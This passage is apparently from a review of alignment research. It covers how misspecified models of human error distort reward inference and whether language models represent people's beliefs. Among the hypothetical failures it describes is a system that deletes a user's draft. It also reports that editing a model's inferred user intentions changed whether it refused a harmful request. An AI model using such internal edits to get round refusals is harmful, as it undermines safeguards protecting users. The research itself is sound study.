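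## Experiments on how accurate a model of human error has to be

To infer what people want, a machine needs assumptions about how they err. Its designers could supply those assumptions, which would require at least a rough theory of human error, or a network might learn them from data. Researchers have tried both, mostly with simulated people whose wishes the researchers chose. The results indicate how wrong a model of human error can be before a machine misjudges what somebody wants, so they bear on the claim that AI's makers need a science of people's minds.

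### One number for all human error

Most of this work starts from Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people's mistakes are random. If V(a) is how good option a is for a person, the probability that she picks it is

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ_b e^(βV(b))

where the sum runs over all her options. The *rationality parameter* β describes how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. If one of two options is two points better than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 0.5 and 99.8% when β is 3. With two options and β = 1, this is the RLHF formula.

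For any positive β, the better option is the more likely choice. A method that relies on the formula therefore has to attribute any consistent mistake to what the person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people usually do, but the formula gives no reason to prefer that explanation over the possibility that she overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

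The formula also makes a strong assumption about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, because the randomness only enters when she chooses. The woman who asked her assistant to clear her calendar doesn't fit this description, since she was wrong about what clearing it would do.

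Even the single number β can be wrong. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated four demonstrators, from random to optimal, and tested the same four values of β on each. Slightly underestimating a demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it, and with little data a deliberate underestimate worked best. This makes sense because a method that overestimates β will treat an accidental choice as evidence of a strong preference.

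All these are cases of *misspecification*, a mismatch between how a learning method assumes people behave and how they actually behave. A more elaborate model can be misspecified too. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that attributes the student's behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards. It might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

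### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could work out people's biases by itself. As the planner, they used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Once the network has learned to do this, researchers can infer the person's reward function by adjusting it until the network's prediction matches what the person did.

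Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers couldn't do this without assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and they tried two methods that each added a further assumption. One assumed that they knew what people wanted on some tasks, so they trained the network first on people's behavior in those tasks. The other assumed that people are close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then let it adapt to the data.

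The simulated people moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Others foresaw the temptation and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their chances of slipping, and some underestimated them. Adding an optimal planner made six kinds of person, and a noisy version of each made twelve. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by acting on the wants it had inferred, averaged over all twelve. The same type of network did the planning in each case.

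| What the method assumed about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, with wants known on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility theorem. When the researchers left out both aids, the method learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do on new grids. It predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that had started from an optimal planner. Choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned least about what people wanted.

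Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the networks planned inaccurately. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation, the share for an optimal person rose to 98.1%, compared with about 87% and 86% for the two learning methods. They concluded that the loss from inaccurate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases, and that designers would need an approach between learning everything and relying on known biases.

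That conclusion holds for people whose mistakes are mild. With two of the noisy kinds of person, the exact calculation got less than 10% of the reward, while both learning methods got at least 79%. Its average over all twelve kinds was 71.9%, lower than that of either learning method.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, at least as a test of what networks can do. It used a value iteration network, a design from 2016. Shah and colleagues expected better planners to make the approach more practical, but better planners wouldn't fix the 2.6%.

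### Assuming the wrong error

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much getting a person's bias wrong harms inferences about what she wants. They also used simulated people, explaining that researchers could check such an inference about a real person only if they already knew what she wanted, and that they would need a theory of her errors to find that out.

The researchers started from the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. By changing one part of the equation at a time, they created simulated people who were short-sighted, optimistic, too confident that they could control chance events, or too afraid of losses. They then calculated what an ideal observer should conclude from watching each one.

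An observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could end up further from the truth than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further away. The observer assumes she has considered both and concludes that she values them about equally, and it becomes more confident in this wrong conclusion each time it sees her do it again.

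However, an observer who knew about a person's bias could often learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions. If she plans seven steps ahead, she does roughly the same thing whichever of the four she has, so the observer learns almost nothing by watching her. If she plans only three steps ahead, she merges unless she cares a great deal about speed, in which case she drives off the road to overtake. On the scale they use, an observer who became certain of her reward function would gain 1.386. The observer gains 0.004 from the far-sighted driver and 0.696 from the short-sighted one, about half of the maximum. All but one of the biases they tried could help the observer in this way at some strength.

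They also tested how precise the observer's knowledge had to be. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on the future, also did better. But the observer needed a precise model to get the extra information that a bias can provide. The benefit of knowing just the type of bias is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use existing psychology, because psychologists have named many types of bias but can rarely say how strong each one is in a given person on a given task.

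It also matters which part of the model is wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper and larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

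In the simulations, the median loss was zero for every class of mistake about which options a person had considered, but the average losses differed a lot. Losses were worst when the person had never considered the best option and had considered some options that the robot didn't know about. These losses were about ten times as large as the largest in the most similar classes of mistake, and in extreme cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A designer who tested such a robot on a few ordinary shopping trips might easily miss the problem.

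### How errors in the model carry over

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a person picks one of two options 57% of the time and the model says 50%, the divergence is about 0.01.

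Their Theorem 2 shows that a nearly correct model can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward when actions can vary continuously. For any model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

An example based on theirs shows how this can happen. People pick numbers between 0 and 1, and some want low numbers while others want high ones. Suppose those who want low numbers also have a weakness for a tiny range just below 1. They rarely pick from it because it is so small, so a model that leaves out this weakness still describes them almost perfectly. But if the only recorded choice comes from that range, the method will wrongly infer that the person wants high numbers.

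Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to be in exactly the place where the data are. Their Theorem 3 excludes them by assuming that the probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward increases, it must not become more likely again as the reward increases further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under this assumption,

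expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls off as the reward moves away from the value that fits it best. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. If the reward is a number between 0 and 1, that's tolerable for some purposes but not for others. If c is only 0.005, the bound is 4, which is useless, since the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway.

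The assumption can fail even for sensible people. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that, with a perfect model of the person, one could infer the right reward from their behaviour. This sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, so Theorem 3 applies only once somebody has made the necessary normative assumptions.

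They then looked for sudden failures in simulations. On grids of eight by four squares, a goal was worth 3 points and a closer stopping place 1 point, and 30% of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of going astray, so they headed for the goal when they should have stopped at the closer place. Others cared too little about the future and stopped early. The method assumed that both were roughly rational. Its error about the goal's value grew gradually with their bias, so small divergences produced small errors. The researchers found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method had to infer where the pad was from simulated pilots, some of whom misjudged their engines while others were still learning.

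Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off to one side. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the inference method a series of models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the method located the pad.

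This is reassuring, though the test was fairly easy. Each model was a mixture of the perfect pilot and the correct model, so every change brought it closer to the correct one. When researchers correct one human bias and leave another in place, their model may not improve as steadily. The experiment also used the imitation in place of the players throughout, so any errors it failed to copy had no effect on the result.

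The researchers built the imitation without a theory of why people misjudge gravity. They could do this because they knew where the pad was, and so knew what the players were trying to do. Shah and colleagues' first method used the same kind of information. For many simple tasks, developers could get it by giving people a goal and recording how they pursue it. This is much harder for open-ended questions, because nobody can assign people their values.

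### Giving less weight to doubtful ratings

Horter and colleagues tried to bring this work closer to the training of language models. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), β varies from one rating to the next. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. For the larger of their two datasets, they set

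β = 1 / (1 + e^(−30(0.40 − D))).

A rating loses half its weight at 0.40, and the 30 makes the drop steep. Both numbers came from trying different values on a separate set of examples.

One of their examples is a problem from psychology. People are told that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If a rater does so and the judge puts D at 0.50, β is about 0.05, and at the start of training the rating has about a twentieth of its usual influence on the reward model. A rating with a D of 0.30 would keep 95% of its weight.

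The judge evaluates the answer as well as the question. A rater trained in statistics might get the Linda problem right, and her rating would be especially useful. When Horter and colleagues had the judge consider only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, the benefit disappeared.

The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases on 30 biases, from which the researchers left out stereotyping. They turned each case into a choice between an unbiased answer and a typical biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these ratings with β fixed at 1 gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time. With the variable β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. Even with five biased ratings for every unbiased one, training with the variable β led to unbiased answers 53.5% of the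 time. The smaller dataset has 205 questions on eight biases. There, the variable β produced 49.2% unbiased answers, compared with 9 or 10% for a fixed β, but the test included only 21 questions, too few to show an improvement over the untrained model.

These effects are large, but the raters were simulated, and the researchers added the biases themselves. In each pair, one answer was right and the other showed a known bias, so a judge that could recognise the biased answer could also have picked the right one without any raters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would preserve what is valuable in human feedback, particularly on questions without a correct answer.

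Another limit of the formula is that β can fall to nearly zero but can't be negative, so the method can ignore a rating but can't reverse it. If every rater makes the same mistake, such as thinking the three o'clock meeting is off, ignoring their ratings leaves the developers with nothing to learn from.

The method also depends on a list of biases that psychologists had already compiled. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. For the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy was above 85%, the trained model improved on the fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. The method therefore does little about biases the judge can't recognise, and nobody tested it on unnamed biases.

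Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human judgements to discount risks paternalism. They think the risk is acceptable where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. On that view, the psychological evidence also justifies overruling the rater.

### Models built from psychology

Other researchers build a theory of human thinking into the model and use data to fill in the details, which is close to the middle way that Shah and colleagues recommended. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) starts from a cognitive science theory that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, which includes only what seems worth the effort of thinking about. For example, a driver about to overtake attends to the car in the next lane and ignores the one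 parked by the road.

People also have habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay too little attention to ice. If she drives across an icy patch, a standard method will tend to infer that she doesn't mind the risk, when she actually planned as if the ice weren't there. Banerjee and colleagues' method takes what the driver wants as given and estimates what she overlooks.

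They tested it on a thousand simulated drivers with different combinations of habits. It was better at detecting habits that made little difference, such as ignoring traffic cones, than at detecting a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car has such bad consequences that the simulated drivers mostly attended to parked cars anyway, which hid the habit. So even with the right theory, the most dangerous blind spots may be the hardest to infer from behaviour. The researchers then applied the method to scenes from real traffic, but the drivers were still simulated.

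Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, studied how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. In an earlier study, people had described using shortcuts, and some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Suppose one patient has one dependent and would gain twelve years of life, and the other has three dependents and would gain ten. Someone using this shortcut treats them as equal on dependents and may choose the first. A model that gives every extra dependent the same weight may predict that this person will choose the second.

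The researchers start from a few axioms. The order in which the patients appear shouldn't matter. If we know how someone compares A with B and B with C, we should be able to work out how she compares A with C. The effect of changing two features of a patient should follow from the effects of changing each alone. With one further technical condition, they prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she gave each feature a score, added up the scores and compared the totals. In their model, she first "edits" each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none", and then decides between the patients. A weaker version of the last axiom allows one feature to change how she treats another.

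Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 participants in two studies, and the models predicted about 90% of choices in both. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a fixed weight, predicted 90% and 89%, so modeling the psychology hardly improved accuracy. It did make the models more informative. In one participant's model, a patient having one dependent rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one, and extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents.

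When the researchers simulated people with known shortcuts, the models recovered those shortcuts well. Nobody knows for certain which rules the real participants used, and their choices alone aren't enough to tell, since logistic regression predicted them almost as well. Cousins and colleagues say a recommender system may only need accurate predictions. They think faithful models matter for decisions like allocating kidneys, where there is no correct answer to check against and people have to assess the reasoning instead.

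### How much science the methods needed

None of these methods used a complete theory of human cognition, and there is little sign that they needed one. Chan and colleagues found that a rough idea of someone's bias was often enough, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments each improvement in the model brought some improvement in the result. This counts against the strong version of the science claim, because we would expect partial knowledge to be of little use if alignment had to wait for a complete theory.

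The experiments support the middle version, at least for systems that learn what people want from their behaviour or ratings. Designers who know nothing about how people err can do worse by trying to learn from people than by not trying. But recordings of people at tasks where their goals are known, or a few labelled examples of each bias, can provide useful knowledge about errors without a scientific explanation of them.

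An AI may also learn some of the science without anyone deliberately teaching it. Horter and colleagues' judge was an ordinary language model that they hadn't trained to detect bias. Its training data probably included discussions of the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, and of many other biases. Developers who use such a judge therefore rely on decades of psychology research done before it was built, even if they have never studied any.

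Simulations can't reveal an error that nobody thought to simulate. The only real people whose errors these studies examined were ten who played a video game and 55 who chose between kidney patients. Researchers programmed all the other errors. The raters who train commercial systems choose between long answers to open-ended questions, and may make errors that nobody has identified yet. Finding those errors will require studying the raters themselves.

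## Tests of whether language models keep track of people's beliefs

Horter and colleagues' judge could recognise many human biases, although they hadn't trained it to do so. Ordinary training might also give a language model a working model of what people believe. If it does, developers could meet the machine claim's requirement for a model of people's minds without anyone supplying a theory of belief.

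### Why a model of people might arise unaided

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If they are right, an assistant that keeps people's affairs in order would have to be a model of those people.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. It covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that these regulators always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call that pattern of responses a model, but by that definition a regulator that did the same thing in every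 state would also have a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which applies more widely. Whenever a system regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. But the observer supplies the interpretation, another observer might attribute different beliefs, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could say that the iron that switches itself off has a belief about whether anyone is using it. This sense of "model" is too weak for the machine claim.

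Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result about an agent in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds that an action has a given result never change. It receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and the number of steps in a goal is its depth, n. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

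They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the odds in its world. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.01 and n = 101, that is about 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent manages longer goals.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of tries, and an ideal agent has to try it ten times. The agent can aim for at most r openings or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If r is 2, it will aim for more than two openings, which has a 62% chance, but if r is 3, it will aim for at most three, which has a 65% chance. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about three times in ten.

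Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need a model of the world. For agents with longer goals, the theorem gives a reason to expect such a model even if nobody built one in. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

It also doesn't follow that the model includes anyone's beliefs. The tasks in the proof involve a single agent that sees the full state of its world, but an agent can't see what another person believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world, but such an agent could still predict people from what has happened to them. For example, an assistant might learn that people who open an email about a cancellation and then ask for a free afternoon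 tend to be upset if it deletes a meeting that was still on. It could use this pattern without representing what those people believe. Such shortcuts would probably become less reliable as the assistant dealt with more people and more kinds of mistake, but the theorem doesn't show when they would fail. The experiments in the paper used small simulated worlds of 20 states, so we need other evidence to find out what language models do.

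### Stories about marbles and popcorn

Researchers began with psychologists' false-belief tests. In a study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories by hand, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues also reported competitive results on such tests in 2024.

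Tomer Ullman had already raised doubts about such results in 2023. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, because she can't see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test, but in many altered versions like this one it still said the character held the false belief. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually go.

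A model that understands beliefs might still fail the altered story because it misses that people can see through transparent bags. But Ullman's examples make a correct answer to the standard story weak evidence of a general ability to track beliefs. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what later models can do.

### Stating a belief and using it

Many newer tests ask whether a model can do anything with a belief that it has correctly identified. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. There are three questions about each story:

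1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", which might reveal what the question is about. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models Gu and colleagues tested. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
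|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

All five models correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould, but they often predicted her behaviour as if she knew about it. Scores well below 50% point to a consistent mistake. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, though nothing in the story suggests the neighbour knew about it. An assistant with this fault might correctly answer that the woman in the calendar example doesn't know her meeting is still on, and then carry out her request as if she did.

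Gu and colleagues then reminded three of the models of their own answers to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. So without the reminder, it often failed to use information it had. GPT-4o improved a lot at predicting behaviour but got only 42.2% on the question about reasonableness. A general instruction to think step by step helped less than the reminder in most cases.

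Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did. This weakens the objection that the third question is unfair because some people would call it unreasonable to buy mouldy chips even if the buyer doesn't know about the mould. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI released GPT-5, the newest model in the table, in August 2025, and current models may have closed some of the gap. The models also predicted behaviour much better in stories about healthcare than in other stories, possibly because safety training makes them careful about drugs and treatments.

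Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues make the same distinction more generally in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). They call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. To separate the two, they had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models gained one point for each win and lost one for each loss.

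Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen about 0.05 points a round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.97 points short, about as bad as choosing at random. Mixtral, the best language model in this test, fell 0.54 points short, while a simple program that learned from past rounds fell only 0.08 short. These models date from 2023, and Riemer and colleagues found that Llama-3 did better.

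That simple program had no notion of belief, so this game can't show whether adapting well to people requires a model of what they believe. Riemer and colleagues say it makes no practical difference whether a system contains such a model, as long as it adapts well. If they are right, a developer could test for functional theory of mind and ignore the machine claim. But their opponent always did the same thing, and people don't. An assistant that learned only from a person's past behaviour might adapt too late when she has just misread an email.

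*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on AI agents, calls this difference between prediction and action a "knowing-doing gap". It also describes an evaluation in which models play characters and state the characters' thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. Researchers have since made tests of functional theory of mind, such as *EnactToM* (2026), for agents that act in an environment.

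### Reading a network's activity

Even perfect answers wouldn't show how a model arrived at them. When a language model reads a story, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each of its layers. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something, such as whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe also predicts correctly on stories it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about Sally's belief.

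*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used probes to read the output of individual attention heads in models that handle images as well as text. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions in the input. Probes on many of these heads could identify what the main character in a scene believed, and some heads represented that belief separately from what was true.

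It is hard to know how impressive a probe's score is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing it with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the complete input could predict it. The share of the available improvement that the probe achieves is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the wording of the stories alone gives a floor of 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 has achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over the wording. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.75, the same probe has achieved 80%. Garg applied this approach to four influential studies of what language models represent. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

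A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers use a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes as it would if the model relied on that information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies such checks to probes and warns that a probe may pick out a pattern that predicts well but isn't the one the model uses. In one test, the study replaced one person's value with another's in a pattern that seemed to represent people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. If the model used that pattern, the decade it predicted should have moved towards the second person's.

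*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) combined the two methods on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers learned to predict sequences involving interacting agents. As their predictions improved, probes began to find a separate representation of each agent's beliefs. The researchers then replaced one agent's represented belief with one from another sequence and compared the new predictions with those an ideal reasoner would make from the changed belief. They concluded that the transformers had learned how beliefs relate to what comes next, rather than just memorising sequences.

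People who expect belief models to arise unaided would hope for a result close to this one, since the representations developed as the network got better at prediction. However, the researchers could calculate what each agent should believe because the agents followed known rules, and nobody can do that for an office worker and her email.

### How Llama works out what Carla believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a large language model gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither sees what the other does, Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but the right answer to what Bob believes it contains is "unknown".

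The model gives each person, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance. It stores Carla's marker and the cup's marker next to the second drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings up copies of their markers and looks back to where the same markers are stored. There it retrieves the information that the answer is the second drink, then looks back again to fetch the word "coffee".

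To test this explanation, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations from just before the answer in this story into the same place in the first one. There were two possibilities:

- If the activations contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea".
- If they contained only an instruction to fetch the first drink, the model should fetch it from the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

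In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, copying the activations at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Copying those after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. A loose association between Carla and her drink would not easily explain the answer "beer".

Other stories included a sentence about whether one person could see what the other was doing. The researchers copied the model's activations for this sentence from a story in which Bob could watch Carla into one in which he couldn't. The model's answer about Bob then changed from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's cup. The researchers traced this effect through the layers and found another lookback, which brings in information about the person observed.

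A sceptic could say that the model is only tracking who filled what, which has no special connection with belief. Earlier research had found similar markers in tasks that didn't involve beliefs. The stories about watching are partial evidence against this objection, because Bob does the same thing in both versions and the answer changes only with what he can see. Whether the mechanism has other uses matters little to the machine claim, as long as it represents the right beliefs.

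The study by Prakash and colleagues has more serious limits. They analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain how it succeeds but not how often. In their basic stories, each person handles a separate container, so someone who misses an event is ignorant rather than mistaken. They did find the same mechanism on BigToM, a set of stories in which a character may miss an event that changes the situation. But their own stories state explicitly who can see whom. An assistant helping the woman with her calendar would have to work out what she believes from an ambiguous request and an email she has already opened.

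### Models of the user

A language model could keep track of Bob and Carla but not of the person typing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) looked for information about users in three openly available models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. After users introduced themselves, probes identified their demographic group from the models' activations with 100% accuracy, whether or not they had stated it.

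Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes of this kind may work much worse in ordinary conversation. They trained probes on prompts with explicit clues about the user. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. The probes may have learned to recognise the clues rather than the model's general picture of the user.

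Holmov and colleagues tried to extract what a language model infers about its user, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. They used two copies of the same model. The first copy read a conversation. A small extra component compressed its activations into 128 numbers and added these to the activations of the second copy, which hadn't seen the conversation. The second copy then had to answer questions about the user, such as which continent she lived in. The researchers adjusted only this component, until the second copy gave roughly the answers that the model gives when it has read the conversation. The second copy could do this only if the 128 numbers contained what the first had inferred about the user.

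The researchers could also change those inferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about a chosen attribute in 78% of tests. Changes of the same size to the raw activations did so in 21% of tests, and random changes in 13%. The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues found that altering what the model had inferred about a user's intentions affected whether it refused the same harmful request.

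This is good evidence that language models represent the user in a way that influences how they behave. But Holmov and colleagues use "user beliefs" to mean the model's beliefs *about* the user, whereas the machine claim is about what the user herself believes. Their 13 attributes include her gender and education, and the closest to her state of mind are ones such as how much she trusts AI. An assistant could have the right value for all 13 and still not represent her belief that her meeting is cancelled. The stories about Bob and Carla test for particular beliefs, but those beliefs belong to invented characters. A causal experiment on how a model represents a particular false belief of the person it is talking to would combine the two approaches and support the machine claim most directly.

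### Systems with beliefs built in

Programmers can also design a system to represent people's beliefs explicitly. In the older approach, they specify how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and the program infers the beliefs and desires that best explain a person's actions. This makes it clear what the program attributes to people, but the programmers have to describe the situation and people's decision-making by hand.

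In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict agents by observing their behaviour and could also make predictions about new agents. But *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network may mix beliefs and desires. Researchers therefore can't simply change one belief and see what the agent would do.

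Doering and colleagues wanted to combine learning with separate, editable beliefs. They simulated pedestrians who could walk to 24 destinations in six categories. Every destination was open, but a pedestrian might falsely believe that some were closed. Each pedestrian first chose a category, then chose a destination in it from those he thought were open. For example, if he normally splits his visits among four cafés 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, but believes that the first has closed, he splits them among the other three 60%, 30% and 10%.

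The system estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten of his earlier walks. To estimate his beliefs, it also considers five recent walks. If he has stopped going to his favourite café, he may think it has closed. The final part of the network uses these estimates and his current path to predict where he is going, without direct access to the earlier walks. Researchers can therefore tell the system that he believes a certain café is closed and see how its prediction changes.

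The design, which predicted pedestrians' destinations from explicit estimates of their beliefs and desires, did better than networks trained without information about beliefs and desires. It did about as well as a network that was trained on the same information but could use the earlier walks directly for its predictions. Training on the pedestrians' beliefs and desires therefore seems to have helped, while the main benefit of the explicit estimates was that researchers could edit them. When they marked a destination as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted probability that he would go there fell, although the effect was complicated.

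This required the researchers to list every belief a pedestrian could have and to tell the network during training which ones he had. They could do this because they had written the simulation. Doering and colleagues point out that real records of people's movements don't come with such labels. The system also can't represent any belief outside its list, and nobody could list everything an office worker might believe about her email.

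Language models don't need such a list, but finding and changing a particular belief in them is much harder. Doering and colleagues think this would take substantial additional engineering. The experiments on Carla's coffee give some idea of the work needed even for a very simple story.

### What the researchers needed from psychology

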